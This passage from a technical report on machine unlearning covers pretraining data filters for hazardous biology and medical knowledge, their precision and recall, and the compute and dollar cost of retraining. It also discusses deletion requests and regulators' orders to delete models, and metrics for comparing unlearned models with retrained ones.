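Making the labelled examples, which the formula leaves out, took about two-thirds of the total. Running the classifier took about 0.25%, which is still more than 0.16%, probably because 8.42% is a share of documents, not tokens. The FLOP count implies that ModernBERT read about 18% of the pretraining tokens, so the flagged documents were probably about twice as long as average. That would make sense, since a longer document has more chances to contain two of the listed terms.

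These percentages should be lower for bigger models, because making the examples takes the same compute whatever the size of the model trained on the filtered data, and $N$ is in the denominator of the formula. For a 70-billion-parameter model, running the same classifier on the same share of the corpus would take about 0.025% of the training compute, a tenth of the figure here.

The FLOP count also leaves out people's time. O'Brien and colleagues got their expert labels from Li and colleagues, who had spent over $200,000 on their questions and datasets. A developer removing a subject that nobody has labelled would have to pay for similar work.

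Having people read the whole corpus is impractical. At one minute each, 400 million documents would take 6.7 million hours, or about 3,300 person-years at 2,000 working hours a year. At $20 an hour, that would cost about $133 million, compared with $476,000 for the compute contract that covered all the pretraining runs in *Deep Ignorance*. Reviewing only the 34.5 million documents that the keyword list flagged would still take about 290 person-years. Reviewing only the 0.94% of pretraining documents that the pipeline removes at a threshold of 0.5 would take about 32 person-years. A large company could afford that, although one minute is a short time in which to judge a technical paper.

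### Counting the mistakes

A filter's precision is the share of removed documents that were truly unwanted, and its recall is the share of unwanted documents that it removed. If the corpus has $T$ documents and the filter removes a share $r$ of them with precision $p$ and recall $q$, then

$$\text{useful documents lost} = (1-p)\,rT$$
$$\text{unwanted documents left} = p\,rT \cdot \frac{1-q}{q}$$

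O'Brien and colleagues report a precision of 44% and a recall of 98% for their keyword list alone, not for their ModernBERT classifier. They measured both on a test set in which 36% of the documents were unwanted, a far higher share than in a web corpus.

The makeup of the test set raises the keyword list's measured recall and lowers its precision. The set includes 7,664 web documents labelled by Llama, which O'Brien and colleagues drew from documents the list had already flagged. The list therefore catches every unwanted document among them and wrongly flags every harmless one. On the rest of the test set, precision was 58.28% and recall 98.02%. Adding 7,664 documents that the list always flags gives exactly the published figures of 44.02% and 98.21%.

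Llama's labels allow a better estimate of the list's precision on the real corpus. Llama labelled about 11% of roughly 75,000 flagged web documents as unwanted. The list flags 8.42% of the pretraining documents, and ModernBERT, at a threshold of 0.5, removes 0.94% of the pretraining documents, which is also about 11% of those flagged. The two figures match partly because ModernBERT was trained on Llama's labels, but 11% still seems more realistic than 44% for web text.

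Recall is harder to estimate. The list did well on the experts' papers, but its terms came from papers in the same collection. Every web document in the test set had passed through the list first, so the test cannot be used to estimate how many unwanted web documents the list misses. The table therefore includes a row with an assumed recall of 90%. All three rows use 410 million documents and a removal rate of 8.42%.

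| Precision | Recall | Useful documents lost | Unwanted documents left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44% | 98% | 19.3 million | 280,000 |
| 11% | 98% | 30.7 million | 70,000 |
| 11% | 90% | 30.7 million | 420,000 |

Because the number of removed documents is fixed here, lower precision means that fewer of them were unwanted. The corpus therefore had fewer unwanted documents to begin with, and fewer remain after filtering.

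At the corpus average of about 1,200 tokens each, the 70,000 remaining documents would still hold around 85 million tokens, more than half as many as Li and colleagues' whole collection of 24,453 unwanted papers. But a document with at most one of 6,178 technical terms probably contains little about the subject, and the filtered models' near-chance scores on one of the tests suggest that they learned little from these documents.

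Losing 31 million useful documents, about 7.5% of the corpus, also did surprisingly little damage to the general scores. The replacement documents probably helped. O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing so much data could still affect a model in ways standard tests do not measure.

Both kinds of mistake also make the retrained model a less reliable reference. If the filter misses unwanted text, the retrained model learns some of the subject, and an unlearned model that retains just as much will look like a success. If the filter removes too much, the retrained model lacks useful knowledge, and a good unlearning method will differ from the reference because it keeps that knowledge.

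### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Many of these mistakes happen because the filter has to keep or remove a whole document. Rathi and Radford's labelled data includes an article about hydroponic farming that briefly mentions *E. coli* and salmonella. A document filter must either remove the whole article or keep the mention. Short passages can matter. Rathi and Radford note that the developers of OpenAI's GPT-2 could get basic French out of it even though it trained on English documents with only occasional scraps of French.

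Rathi and Radford instead label every token as medical or not, and try two ways of filtering out the medical ones. In *loss masking*, the model still reads a medical token as context but is not trained to predict it. In *removal*, they also replace the token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it.

The difference between loss masking and removal matters because a retrained model serves as the reference on the grounds that no training step used the forget set. Under loss masking, this is not strictly true. When the model predicts an ordinary word that follows a medical one, the gradient depends on how the model processed the medical word, so the model can still learn something about medicine. Removing the medical words prevents this but leaves sentences with missing words.

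Single tokens are harder to label than documents. Rathi and Radford used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks down a model's activations on each token into a few features drawn from many thousands. Many of these features correspond to a recognisable topic. They took a ready-made sparse autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 9B, had one of Anthropic's Claude models describe each feature, and had another pick out the medical ones. After they discarded features with unreliable descriptions, 600 medical features remained.

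A token counts as medical if at least two of these features are at least four standard deviations above their average on it. One feature would not be enough, because the broader ones are also active on biochemistry. The label then spreads to neighbouring tokens on which at least one medical feature is active, until no more tokens qualify. The whole phrase "insert the catheter" therefore gets the label, not just "catheter".

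Rathi and Radford labelled only a sample this way, because running a 9-billion-parameter model over the whole corpus would have taken more compute than training the models they wanted to study, the largest of which had 1.8 billion parameters. They then trained a small classifier on 8.2 million tokens from the sample. The classifier uses two small language models, one reading forwards and the other backwards, because the meaning of a word like "virus" depends on the text on both sides. They report that it has 224 million parameters. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number up to 1, was 0.894 on web text, while ModernBERT-Large, a larger model, scored 0.812.

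This method uses no keyword list, so the classifier has to process the whole corpus. By the earlier formula, running a 224-million-parameter classifier would take about 4% of the compute needed to train a 1.8-billion-parameter model, and about 0.1% of that needed to train a 70-billion-parameter one.

Token filtering keeps more useful text than document filtering. Rathi and Radford's document classifier flagged 18% of the documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. A document filter would discard the non-medical half too. It would also miss medical text in other documents, because about 77% of all documents contained at least one medical token.

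To test whether this affects the trained models, they trained 521-million-parameter models on data from each kind of filter, removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens. Among models that were equally bad at predicting medical text, those trained with token filtering were better at predicting biology text.

They also measured the effect by estimating how much compute an unfiltered model would need to match the filtered one at medicine. For the largest models, it would need less than 1/7,000 of the filtered model's compute when the filter removed tokens, and about 1/30 when it removed whole documents. Filtering became more effective as models grew over the range they tested. They caution that this could reverse for much larger models, which might learn a capability from the few examples the filter misses.

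Token filtering also worked better than document filtering when the models were trained to refuse medical questions but answer ordinary ones. Models with token filtering refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and did not refuse noticeably more ordinary ones. Models with document filtering refused both kinds at nearly the same rate. A developer who wants refusals as a second layer of protection therefore has a reason to prefer token filtering, though this result comes from one fairly small model size.

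Filtering only the later part of training doesn't save much work. When Rathi and Radford began filtering 40% of the way through, it was also about ten times less effective than filtering from the start.

### Noisy labels and partly known forget sets

Even Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with the sparse-autoencoder labels on 11% of tokens. To see how much errors matter, they randomly flipped some of its labels and trained models on the resulting data. A small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective when the labels were good, but made less difference when they were already bad.

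A developer can partly make up for a poor classifier by lowering its threshold, so that it removes almost all the unwanted text along with a lot of useful text. A large enough model can then learn the useful subjects from what is left. Rathi and Radford found that this worked better as models grew, but the models were worse at everything for a given amount of training. A developer with plenty of data and compute can accept this loss more easily.

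They also tried labels that take less work to produce. In one experiment, Claude labelled whole documents or sentences, and each token took the label of the document or sentence it was in. Classifiers trained on these labels were only slightly worse than those trained on token labels, which makes this approach useful for subjects where no sparse autoencoder has suitable features.

Unlearning is harder when a developer wants to undo the effect of bad data but has found only some of it. Researchers call this task *corrective unlearning*. Suppose an attacker slips 1,000 misleading documents into the corpus and the developer finds 100. Retraining without those 100 unlearns them exactly, but the new model still learns from the other 900. The developer wants a reference model trained without all 1,000, but nobody can train it until someone finds the rest.

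Capability removal nearly always starts from a sample of the material on a subject. Deleting only the 24,453 papers that Li and colleagues collected would leave everything else on the web that explains the same material, so the filter has to generalise from the known examples to the unknown ones.

Rathi and Radford tested how well this works with imperfect labels. They trained a weak classifier on part of their labelled data, used it to label other data, and trained a stronger classifier on those labels. The stronger classifier was more accurate than the weak one at labelling tokens, but less accurate at labelling documents. So token-level labelling seems to suffer less from inaccurate initial labels.

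This does not fully answer the worry about partly known data. A weak classifier makes mistakes throughout the subject, and a better model may average them out. But if the sample has no examples from some branch of the subject, every later classifier may miss that branch, and the retrained model could learn it well. Gradient routing, an alternative, is meant to confine a subject to certain weights during training and may tolerate imperfect labels.

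### What developers disclose

Rathi and Radford write that most leading laboratories use at least basic filtering for safety. By mid-2025, according to O'Brien and colleagues, several large companies had mentioned filtering pretraining data for harmful content, but none had given precise details about what they removed, how much of it, or how they checked the result.

OpenAI, for example, filtered the pretraining data for its 2025 open-weight model for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", according to the model card quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that OpenAI had hinted at some filtering for its earlier model GPT-4o as well. She attributed the companies' secrecy to competition and fear of copyright claims.

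Anthropic has published more about its filtering than most developers. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and compared six classifiers for finding it. These ranged from searching for the names of dangerous things to prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, with written rules about harmful content. Another flagged any document that a model trained on harmful text predicted much better than an ordinary model did.

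They had no labelled documents, so they generated some by having language models answer harmful and harmless science questions. The prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified these best, with an F1 score of 0.96, followed by a small fine-tuned model with 0.94. Claude was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they scanned it with the small model and also tried adding Claude as a second check.

The second check made the results worse. Models trained on data from the two-step filter did slightly better on the harmful questions than models trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web documents differ too much from the synthetic ones on which Claude had scored so well. The keyword list's 44% precision was the same kind of problem, which suggests that developers should test a filter on documents from the corpus they plan to use.

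With the small model alone, accuracy on the harmful questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing gives 25%, Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33% reduction in what the model knew. The same calculation on O'Brien and colleagues' multiple-choice scores gives 42% to 50%, depending on the filter, although the tests and models differ. Chen and colleagues found no significant drop in general knowledge, prose, code or science, and noisier results in mathematics. Their model, described only as medium-sized, was not far above chance on the harmful questions before filtering, so the experiment is little evidence of how filtering would affect a model that knows the subject well.

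In a later post, Anthropic calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces a single model with a fixed set of capabilities. A company might want to let verified biologists use knowledge that it withholds from everyone else, which a single filtered model cannot do. Rathi and Radford suggest that a developer could train the removed material back into a separate version for trusted users, which would avoid a second full training run.

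The public results also do not all agree. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien was pleased that Anthropic's team had reached the same broad conclusion as his own with different methods, but he found both results hard to reconcile with negative ones from OpenAI. Differences in the filters, the replacement text or the size of the models could explain the disagreement, but outsiders cannot tell which without details that companies have mostly not published.

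## What retraining costs in compute

After filtering, the developer still has to train the model, and for a large model this is by far the biggest expense. The usual estimate for a model with $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens of training text is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $C$ is the number of FLOP. The estimate doesn't depend on the details of the model's design, so anyone who knows the two numbers can work out roughly what a training run takes.

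### Where the 6 comes from

Most of a language model's weights sit in matrices, grids of numbers that turn one list of activations into another. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models trained on satellite data, works through the count for a single matrix. Let $x$ be the activations going in, $y$ those coming out, $W$ the weights and $\mathcal{L}$ the loss. Training on one token takes three steps:

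$$y = xW^{\top} \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial y} W \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W} = \left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial y}\right)^{\top} x$$

The first step is the forward pass, which computes the layer's output. The other two steps make up the backward pass. The second calculates how the loss depends on the layer's input, which the previous layer uses in its own backward pass, and the third calculates how the loss depends on the weights. Each step takes about one multiplication and one addition per weight for each token, so the three together take about 6 FLOP per weight. For example, a layer with three inputs and two outputs has six weights and takes about 36 FLOP per token. Running a trained classifier requires only the forward pass, so it takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token.

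This count leaves out the work of comparing each token with the others in the passage, which is part of a mechanism called attention. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) gives a fuller count for the forward pass on one token:

$$2N + 2\,n_{\text{layer}}\,n_{\text{ctx}}\,d_{\text{attn}}$$

Here $n_{\text{layer}}$ is the number of layers, $n_{\text{ctx}}$ the length of the passage in tokens and $d_{\text{attn}}$ the number of activations that attention uses per token. The models in *Deep Ignorance* have 32 layers and a $d_{\text{attn}}$ of 4,096, and they trained on passages of 2,048 tokens, so the second term adds only about 4%. With passages of 131,072 tokens, the second term would be about 2.5 times as large as the first, and $6ND$ would seriously underestimate the compute.

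For models that use only some of their weights on each token, as many large ones do, $N$ should count only the weights used per token.

Because $N$ and $D$ multiply, a model with ten times the parameters, trained on ten times the text, takes 100 times the compute.

### The *Deep Ignorance* models

For 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens, the rule gives

$$6 \times (6.9 \times 10^9) \times (5.5 \times 10^{11}) \approx 2.3 \times 10^{22} \text{ FLOP}$$

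O'Brien and colleagues report a higher figure, $3.14 \times 10^{22}$, or about $8.32ND$. Most of the difference comes from activation checkpointing, a common way to save memory by discarding many of the activations from the forward pass and computing them again when the backward pass needs them. This extra forward pass raises the coefficient of $ND$ from 6 to 8. Including attention, as in the fuller count above, raises it to about 8.31, close to the reported 8.32.

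They trained on Nvidia H100 GPUs, which averaged 558 trillion FLOP per second, or 56% of the chip's advertised peak of 989 trillion. One training run therefore took

$$\frac{3.14 \times 10^{22}}{5.58 \times 10^{14} \times 3600} \approx 15{,}630 \text{ GPU-hours}$$

With 128 GPUs, that is about five days.

The measured speed includes the repeated forward passes, so it has to be used with the larger FLOP count. Dividing $2.3 \times 10^{22}$ by that speed gives only about 11,300 GPU-hours, which is too low. If we count only the $6ND$ FLOP that training needs in principle, each GPU ran at about 405 trillion FLOP per second, or 41% of peak. This is the better speed to use with the $6ND$ rule when planning a similar run.

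### Filtering takes more time than its FLOP suggest

The filtering run took about 1.5 days on 80 H100s, or 2,880 GPU-hours. That is about 18% of the time needed to train one model, though filtering used only 0.83% as many FLOP.

The two shares differ because the GPUs did far less arithmetic per second while filtering than while training. If the 2,880 hours included generating the synthetic examples, each GPU averaged about 25 trillion FLOP per second, less than a twentieth of its training speed. If the hours covered only running the classifier, the average was about 7 trillion.

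Several things probably contributed to the gap. GPUs are fastest when they multiply large matrices without interruption, and a small classifier has smaller matrices than the language model whose data it filters. Documents also vary in length, which makes it harder to keep every GPU busy. The keyword search runs on ordinary processors, so it adds nothing to the FLOP count, but any GPUs reserved for the job may sit idle while it runs. O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier in 32-bit arithmetic, which is much slower on an H100 than the 16-bit arithmetic they used for the language models. If they also ran it in 32-bit, that would explain a large part of the gap.

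Cloud companies charge for time, so 18% is the more useful figure for a budget. The share for each model is smaller if a developer uses the same filtered corpus for several models, as O'Brien and colleagues did. A faster filtering program would also reduce the share, but writing one may not be worth the effort for a job that lasts a day and a half.

### Turning GPU-hours into dollars

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends in AI, converts FLOP to money with this formula:

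$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{FLOP}}{\text{peak speed} \times \text{utilization} \times 3600} \times \text{price per GPU-hour}$$

Utilization is the share of the chip's peak speed that goes into useful training, such as the 41% above. The rental price is harder to estimate because it has changed a lot. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Renting without a long commitment costs more. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026) gives the hourly rate at Nebius, a cloud company, as $4.50 from 1 October 2026, up from $3.85.

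The table applies these prices to the two *Deep Ignorance* runs and to the much larger run that produced Grok 4, xAI's 2025 model.

| Run | GPU-hours | At $1.70 | At $2.35 | At $4.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering, *Deep Ignorance* | 2,880 | $4,900 | $6,800 | $13,000 |
| Training one *Deep Ignorance* model | 15,632 | $26,600 | $36,700 | $70,300 |
| Training Grok 4 | 246 million | $418 million | $578 million | $1.1 billion |

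At this price, a university laboratory could afford to retrain a 6.9-billion-parameter model, but it might not be able to find the chips. When SemiAnalysis looked for as few as 64 H100s or H200s (a related chip) in early 2026, half the providers it asked had none left.

Epoch AI estimated the figure of 246 million GPU-hours and priced the run at about $490 million, assuming $1.90 to $2.20 per GPU-hour. It got the same total by adding the electricity bill to the value that purchased GPUs would lose during the run, so the cost should be roughly the same whether a company owns or rents its chips.

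Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, which is about 22,000 times the $6ND$ estimate for a *Deep Ignorance* model. In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4's training run as the largest known.

Epoch AI based the estimate on what was known about Grok 3 and an assumption about how much xAI had scaled up since, not on the $6ND$ rule. It warned that xAI's public statements are often vague. The two numbers imply that each GPU did about 565 trillion useful FLOP per second, or 57% of the H100's peak at 16-bit precision. That seems high next to the 41% in *Deep Ignorance*, although xAI may have used faster, lower-precision arithmetic for some of the work. At 41%, the same run would take about 342 million GPU-hours and cost about $800 million at $2.35 per GPU-hour.

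Estimates for other closed models are even rougher. Epoch AI marks its figure of $1.5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 as "Speculative" because it inferred it mostly from guesses about earlier models. It estimated the compute for Claude 3.7 Sonnet from a comment that training cost "a few tens of millions of dollars", so the compute estimate can't be used to check that price independently. There seem to be no public estimates for the leading closed models of 2026. Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so some of the 2026 models may well have cost more to train than Grok 4.

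### What the formula leaves out

The rule covers a single successful training run. A commercial developer also has to repeat post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions, refuse some requests and use tools. O'Brien and colleagues skipped formal instruction tuning because they only needed their models to answer single questions, so their GPU-hours leave out most of this work. The developer then has to repeat the safety tests, since the retrained model may behave differently from the old one in ways unrelated to the removed data. Testing takes staff time and may delay a release by weeks.

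Failed runs and experiments cost money too. Apart from versions with added safeguards or synthetic documents, the released *Deep Ignorance* models seem to come from four pretraining runs and six much shorter annealing runs. Together these amount to about 4.2 full runs, or 65,000 GPU-hours, which would cost about $154,000 at $2.35 an hour. The compute contract for the project's pretraining runs was $476,000, about three times as much. A higher hourly price may explain some of the difference, and the rest presumably paid for experiments, idle time and runs that didn't produce a released model.

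A fair reference for judging unlearning methods may also need several retrained models, like the ten image classifiers that Yong and colleagues trained. Ten *Deep Ignorance* models would cost about $367,000 at $2.35 per GPU-hour, which a well-funded research group might be able to afford. Ten runs at the scale of Grok 4 would cost $5.8 billion.

In capability removal, changing the filter requires another training run. If tests show that the retrained model retains too much knowledge of virology, the developer can lower the classifier's threshold and filter the corpus again fairly quickly, but must then train a new model on the result. It therefore makes sense to try filters on smaller models first. A trial with a tenth of the parameters and a tenth of the tokens takes about 1% of the compute of a full run, so ten trials take about 10%. But small models may not show which filter works best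 at full size, because the effect of filtering changed with model size in Rathi and Radford's experiments.

### A new model and a finished one

How much of this a developer pays depends on when they decide to remove the data. A developer who is about to train a new model would pay for the training run anyway, so they pay extra only for labelling and filtering. The model may also perform worse if the filter removes useful documents along with the unwanted ones. For a *Deep Ignorance* model, the GPU time for filtering costs about $6,800 at $2.35 an hour. A developer who has already trained a model on unfiltered data pays for filtering and a second full training run, about $43,500 in total.

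The gap widens for larger models, because the cost of filtering depends on the size of the corpus, not the size of the model. Filtering 15 trillion tokens at the speed of the *Deep Ignorance* run would take about 79,000 GPU-hours and cost about $185,000, compared with $578 million to retrain a model like Grok 4. The token count is only an illustration, because xAI has not published the size of Grok 4's training data. Even with a few hundred thousand dollars more for experts to label examples, filtering before training would cost less than a thousandth as much as retraining.

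The effect of losing data is harder to estimate. If the developer doesn't replace the removed documents, the training run takes less compute, but the model learns from less text. O'Brien and colleagues replaced the removed documents, so their filtered models took as much compute to train as the unfiltered one. A developer who removed a subject closer to the product's main use might have to buy or write replacement text.

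Some cases fall between these two. If the unwanted data entered only during annealing, the developer can restart from the model saved before that stage and repeat the last 50 billion tokens, about 9% of the run. A company that releases a new model every few months can leave the data out of the next one and use only the smaller amount of compute, as long as it is acceptable for people to keep using the old model until then. The compute needed for retraining in practice therefore depends a lot on how soon the data has to be gone.

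Waiting helps less if the developer has published the weights, because people who downloaded the old model can keep it and retraining won't change their copies. Developers of open-weight models therefore have the strongest reason to filter before the first training run.

### Repeated deletion requests

Privacy law creates a different problem because people can request deletion at any time. If each run takes $C$ units of compute and the developer retrains after every one of $m$ requests in a year, the yearly total is $mC$. If the developer instead collects requests and retrains $k$ times a year, the total is $kC$ however many requests arrive, or $kC/m$ per request.

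The next table assumes 1,000 requests a year and $2.35 per GPU-hour.

| When the developer retrains | Runs per year | *Deep Ignorance* model | Grok 4 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every request | 1,000 | $36.7 million | $578 billion |
| Every week | 52 | $1.9 million | $30 billion |
| Every month | 12 | $441,000 | $6.9 billion |
| Once a year | 1 | $36,700 | $578 million |

Retraining after every request would be impractical even for the smaller model. A new request would arrive about every nine hours, while each run takes five days, so the developer would need about 14 clusters of 128 GPUs running all year. Monthly retraining would reduce the cost to about $440 per request.

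Batching makes people wait. With $k$ evenly spaced runs a year, they wait on average $1/(2k)$ of a year for the next run to start, and then for that run to finish. On the monthly schedule, someone who asks just after a run has started waits about 35 days in all.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation normally gives a company one month to respond to a request to erase personal data, with up to two more months for complicated cases. If the deadline applies to trained models, which is still debated, retraining a small model every month could come close to meeting it. A run like Grok 4's would take over 100 days on 100,000 H100s, so it would miss even the extended deadline, and those chips could complete only three such runs a year.

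Because retraining takes this much compute, developers look for alternatives when deletion requests keep coming. One is to divide the training data among separate parts of a model, so that each deletion affects only some of them. Distilling an unlearned model into new weights still takes its own training run, so a developer would want to batch requests for that too.

### When a regulator orders a model deleted

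Sometimes a company is not allowed to keep the original model. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has several times required companies to delete models along with the data used to build them. Legal writers often call this "algorithmic disgorgement", by analogy with orders to hand over profits made illegally.

In 2021 the FTC settled with Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, over allegations that it had misled users about face recognition and kept the photos of people who deactivated their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photos, along with the models and algorithms it had developed with its users' photos. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had to pay a $1.5 million penalty and destroy any algorithms derived from data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without their parents' permission. In 2023 the pharmacy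 chain Rite Aid had to delete images from its in-store face recognition system and any algorithms developed from them.

These orders do not require retraining, and a company could stop offering the product instead. If it wants a replacement, it has to build one from data it is allowed to use and pay for the whole training run. Approximate unlearning would probably not be enough under an order like Everalbum's, because even if the company fine-tuned the model to forget the photos, it would still have used them to develop it.

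None of these cases involved a large language model, which costs far more to train than a face recognition system costs to rebuild. For a model the size of Grok 4, the replacement training run alone would cost nearly 400 times the penalty that WW paid. The company would also have no model to use during the months of retraining, unless it had an older one that the order didn't cover.

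## Testing an unlearned model against the retrained one

A developer who can't afford to retrain a commercial model can still test a cheaper unlearning method on a small one. The developer trains an original model and several others on filtered data, applies the unlearning method to the original, and compares the result with the models trained on filtered data. The comparison usually starts with outputs, continues with internal activations, and ends with relearning tests on both the unlearned and the retrained models.

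### Training a fair comparison model

The retrained model should differ from the original only in its training data, so the researcher keeps the design, learning rate and other settings the same. Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026), in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, did this with models that answer questions about images. They fine-tuned each original model on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, and the retrained model on the 900 they planned to keep. They repeated only the fine-tuning, as a proxy for retraining from random weights.

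They also checked that the original model had learned something worth removing, by requiring it to score at least 15 percentage points higher than the retrained model on the forget questions. They left out a benchmark about fictitious people because the original model got 18.9% right and the retrained model 6.2%. With only about 100 forget questions, a gap that small makes it hard to tell a good method from a bad one.

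Duplicates can spoil the comparison too. One of their benchmarks, MMBench, has 4,377 entries but only 1,175 different questions, because most questions appear several times with the answers in a different order. A random split would put copies of about half the forget questions in the retain set, so the retrained model would train on questions it was supposed to exclude.

The researcher also has to decide whether to replace the removed text. Lee and colleagues didn't replace the Korean text in their language experiment, so the retrained model trained on half as many tokens as the original. This could distort a relearning test, since a model with less training may be slower to learn anything. In their arithmetic experiment, they replaced the multiplication and division problems with more English text, so both models trained on about 100 million tokens.

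The researcher should retrain the model several times with different random seeds and keep the original model as a baseline. If the unlearned model is further from the retrained models than the original is, the developer would have done better to keep the original.

### Forget quality

Maini and colleagues' test on invented authors includes a widely used comparison of outputs. For each question $q$ about a removed author, the researcher computes a truth ratio:

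$$R = \frac{\text{average of } P(\text{wrong answer} \mid q)^{1/\text{length}}}{P(\text{right answer} \mid q)^{1/\text{length}}}$$

The exponents stop long answers from scoring lower just for being long. The right answer is a paraphrase, because fine-tuning makes the exact wording of the training data unusually likely. The five wrong answers keep the same form but change the facts. For a question about which genre Carmen Montenegro writes in, the right answer is historical fiction and one of the wrong answers is romance.

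Suppose a test question is about a woman whose data is to be unlearned. The original model gives the right answer a length-adjusted probability of 0.60 and the wrong answers an average of 0.15, so $R$, the wrong-answer average divided by the right-answer probability, is 0.25. A model retrained without the data about her might give 0.30 and 0.27, so $R$ is 0.9.

The next step is to compare the unlearned model's truth ratios on the whole forget set with the retrained model's. For every possible value of $R$, the researcher works out what share of each model's ratios fall below it, and finds the value where the two shares differ most. This largest gap, $D$, is the statistic in the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. When both models answer the same $n$ questions, the formula that Maini and colleagues give simplifies to

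$$p = 2e^{-nD^2}$$

with a maximum of 1. This p-value is roughly the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. Maini and colleagues call it *forget quality*, and a high value counts as good unlearning.

For example, suppose the forget set has 40 questions about two authors. If 26 of the unlearned model's ratios and 18 of the retrained model's are below 0.8, and the gap is no larger at any other ratio, then $D$ is 0.65 − 0.45 = 0.2 and $p$ is about 0.40. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the test finds no significant difference between the models. With 400 questions about 20 authors, the same $D$ gives a $p$ of about $2 \times 10^{-7}$, and the unlearned model clearly fails. Forget quality therefore depends on the number of questions as well as on how different the models are, so scores for forget sets of different sizes aren't comparable.

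To check the measure, Maini and colleagues compared retrained models that had trained on different shares of the data. On forget questions that none of these models had seen, the p-values were between 0.77 and 0.99. Comparing a retrained model with the original gave a p-value of $2 \times 10^{-19}$. None of the four unlearning methods they tried on Llama-2-7B produced a p-value above 0.01 when forgetting two authors.

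A model that outputs gibberish can also score high, because it may assign equally low probabilities to right and wrong answers, which gives truth ratios much like the retrained model's. Maini and colleagues therefore report a second score for how well the model answers other questions. This score is the harmonic mean of nine measurements, so a very low result on any one pulls it down.

Papers also use the name "forget quality" for different numbers. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) uses the p-value itself, while *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) uses its base-10 logarithm, which turns 0.40 into about −0.4. *SOUL* (2024) uses $1 - p$ and treats a larger difference between the forget and retain sets as success. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* also found that the result depends heavily on whether the researcher scores the model on the original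 answers or on paraphrases.

### Comparing outputs on each example

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test pools the truth ratios from all the questions, so a model that has forgotten one author too thoroughly and another hardly at all could still roughly match the retrained model's distribution.

Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, avoid this by comparing image classifiers on one image at a time. They use the classifier's margin, which is roughly how strongly it favours the correct class over the others. They record the margin for 100 retrained models and 100 unlearned ones, which gives two distributions for each image. Then they calculate the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between them:

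$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_m P(m) \log \frac{P(m)}{Q(m)}$$

$P(m)$ is the share of retrained models with margin $m$, and $Q(m)$ is the share of unlearned models with that margin. The result is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

If both distributions are normal, with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and means $\mu_R$ and $\mu_U$, the divergence is $(\mu_R - \mu_U)^2 / 2\sigma^2$. Suppose the retrained models' margins on some image have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Unlearned models with a mean margin of 3 have a divergence of 2, and so do those with a mean of −1, because the divergence increases whether models forget too little or too much.

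Georgiev and colleagues report the 95th percentile across images as well as the average, because an average can obscure a few badly handled images. The drawback is that the test needs many models. Organisers of a 2023 unlearning competition recommended a similar approach with more than 500 copies, which Maini and colleagues ruled out for language models because it would take too much computing.

Looking at single examples also shows why many fine-tuning methods fail to match the retrained model. They raise the loss on the forget set without a way to tell how high it should go for each example. The loss should barely change on an image with near-copies in the retain set, but change a lot on an unusual one. When Georgiev and colleagues tracked the method SCRUB, different images reached the retrained model's level at different times, and many then went past it.

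Lee and colleagues report an extreme case in which gradient difference raised a model's loss on Korean text from about 3.5 to 35. Guessing uniformly among the roughly 256,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary would give a loss of about 12.5, so the unlearned model did far worse than random guessing. A retrained model would be unlikely to do that badly.

### Predicting what a retrained model would output

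If a developer knew the right output for each example, they could train the original model to match it. Georgiev and colleagues first tested this with real retrained models, fine-tuning the original classifier to reproduce a retrained model's outputs on the forget set and a small sample of the retain set. By their measure, the result came close to the retrained models using less than 5% of the compute of full retraining. Partial retraining needed more than 60% to do as well on the forget set.

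This needs the retrained model that unlearning is supposed to replace, so they then predicted its outputs instead. To do this, they train many models on random subsets of the data and record each one's output on some image $x$. A regression then estimates how much each training example $i$ raises or lowers that output, a number written $\beta_i(x)$. To predict the output after deleting a forget set $F$, they start from the original model's output $f(x)$ and subtract the effects of the deleted examples:

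$$\hat{f}(x) = f(x) - \sum_{i \in F} \beta_i(x)$$

If the original model's margin on an image is 5.0, and the three deleted examples have effects of 2.0, 0.5 and −0.3, the predicted margin without them is 2.8. Fine-tuning the original model towards these predictions worked nearly as well as fine-tuning it towards real retrained outputs. When the forget set contains related images, the prediction has to include how similar examples affect one another. For random forget sets, counting only each example's effect on itself was enough.

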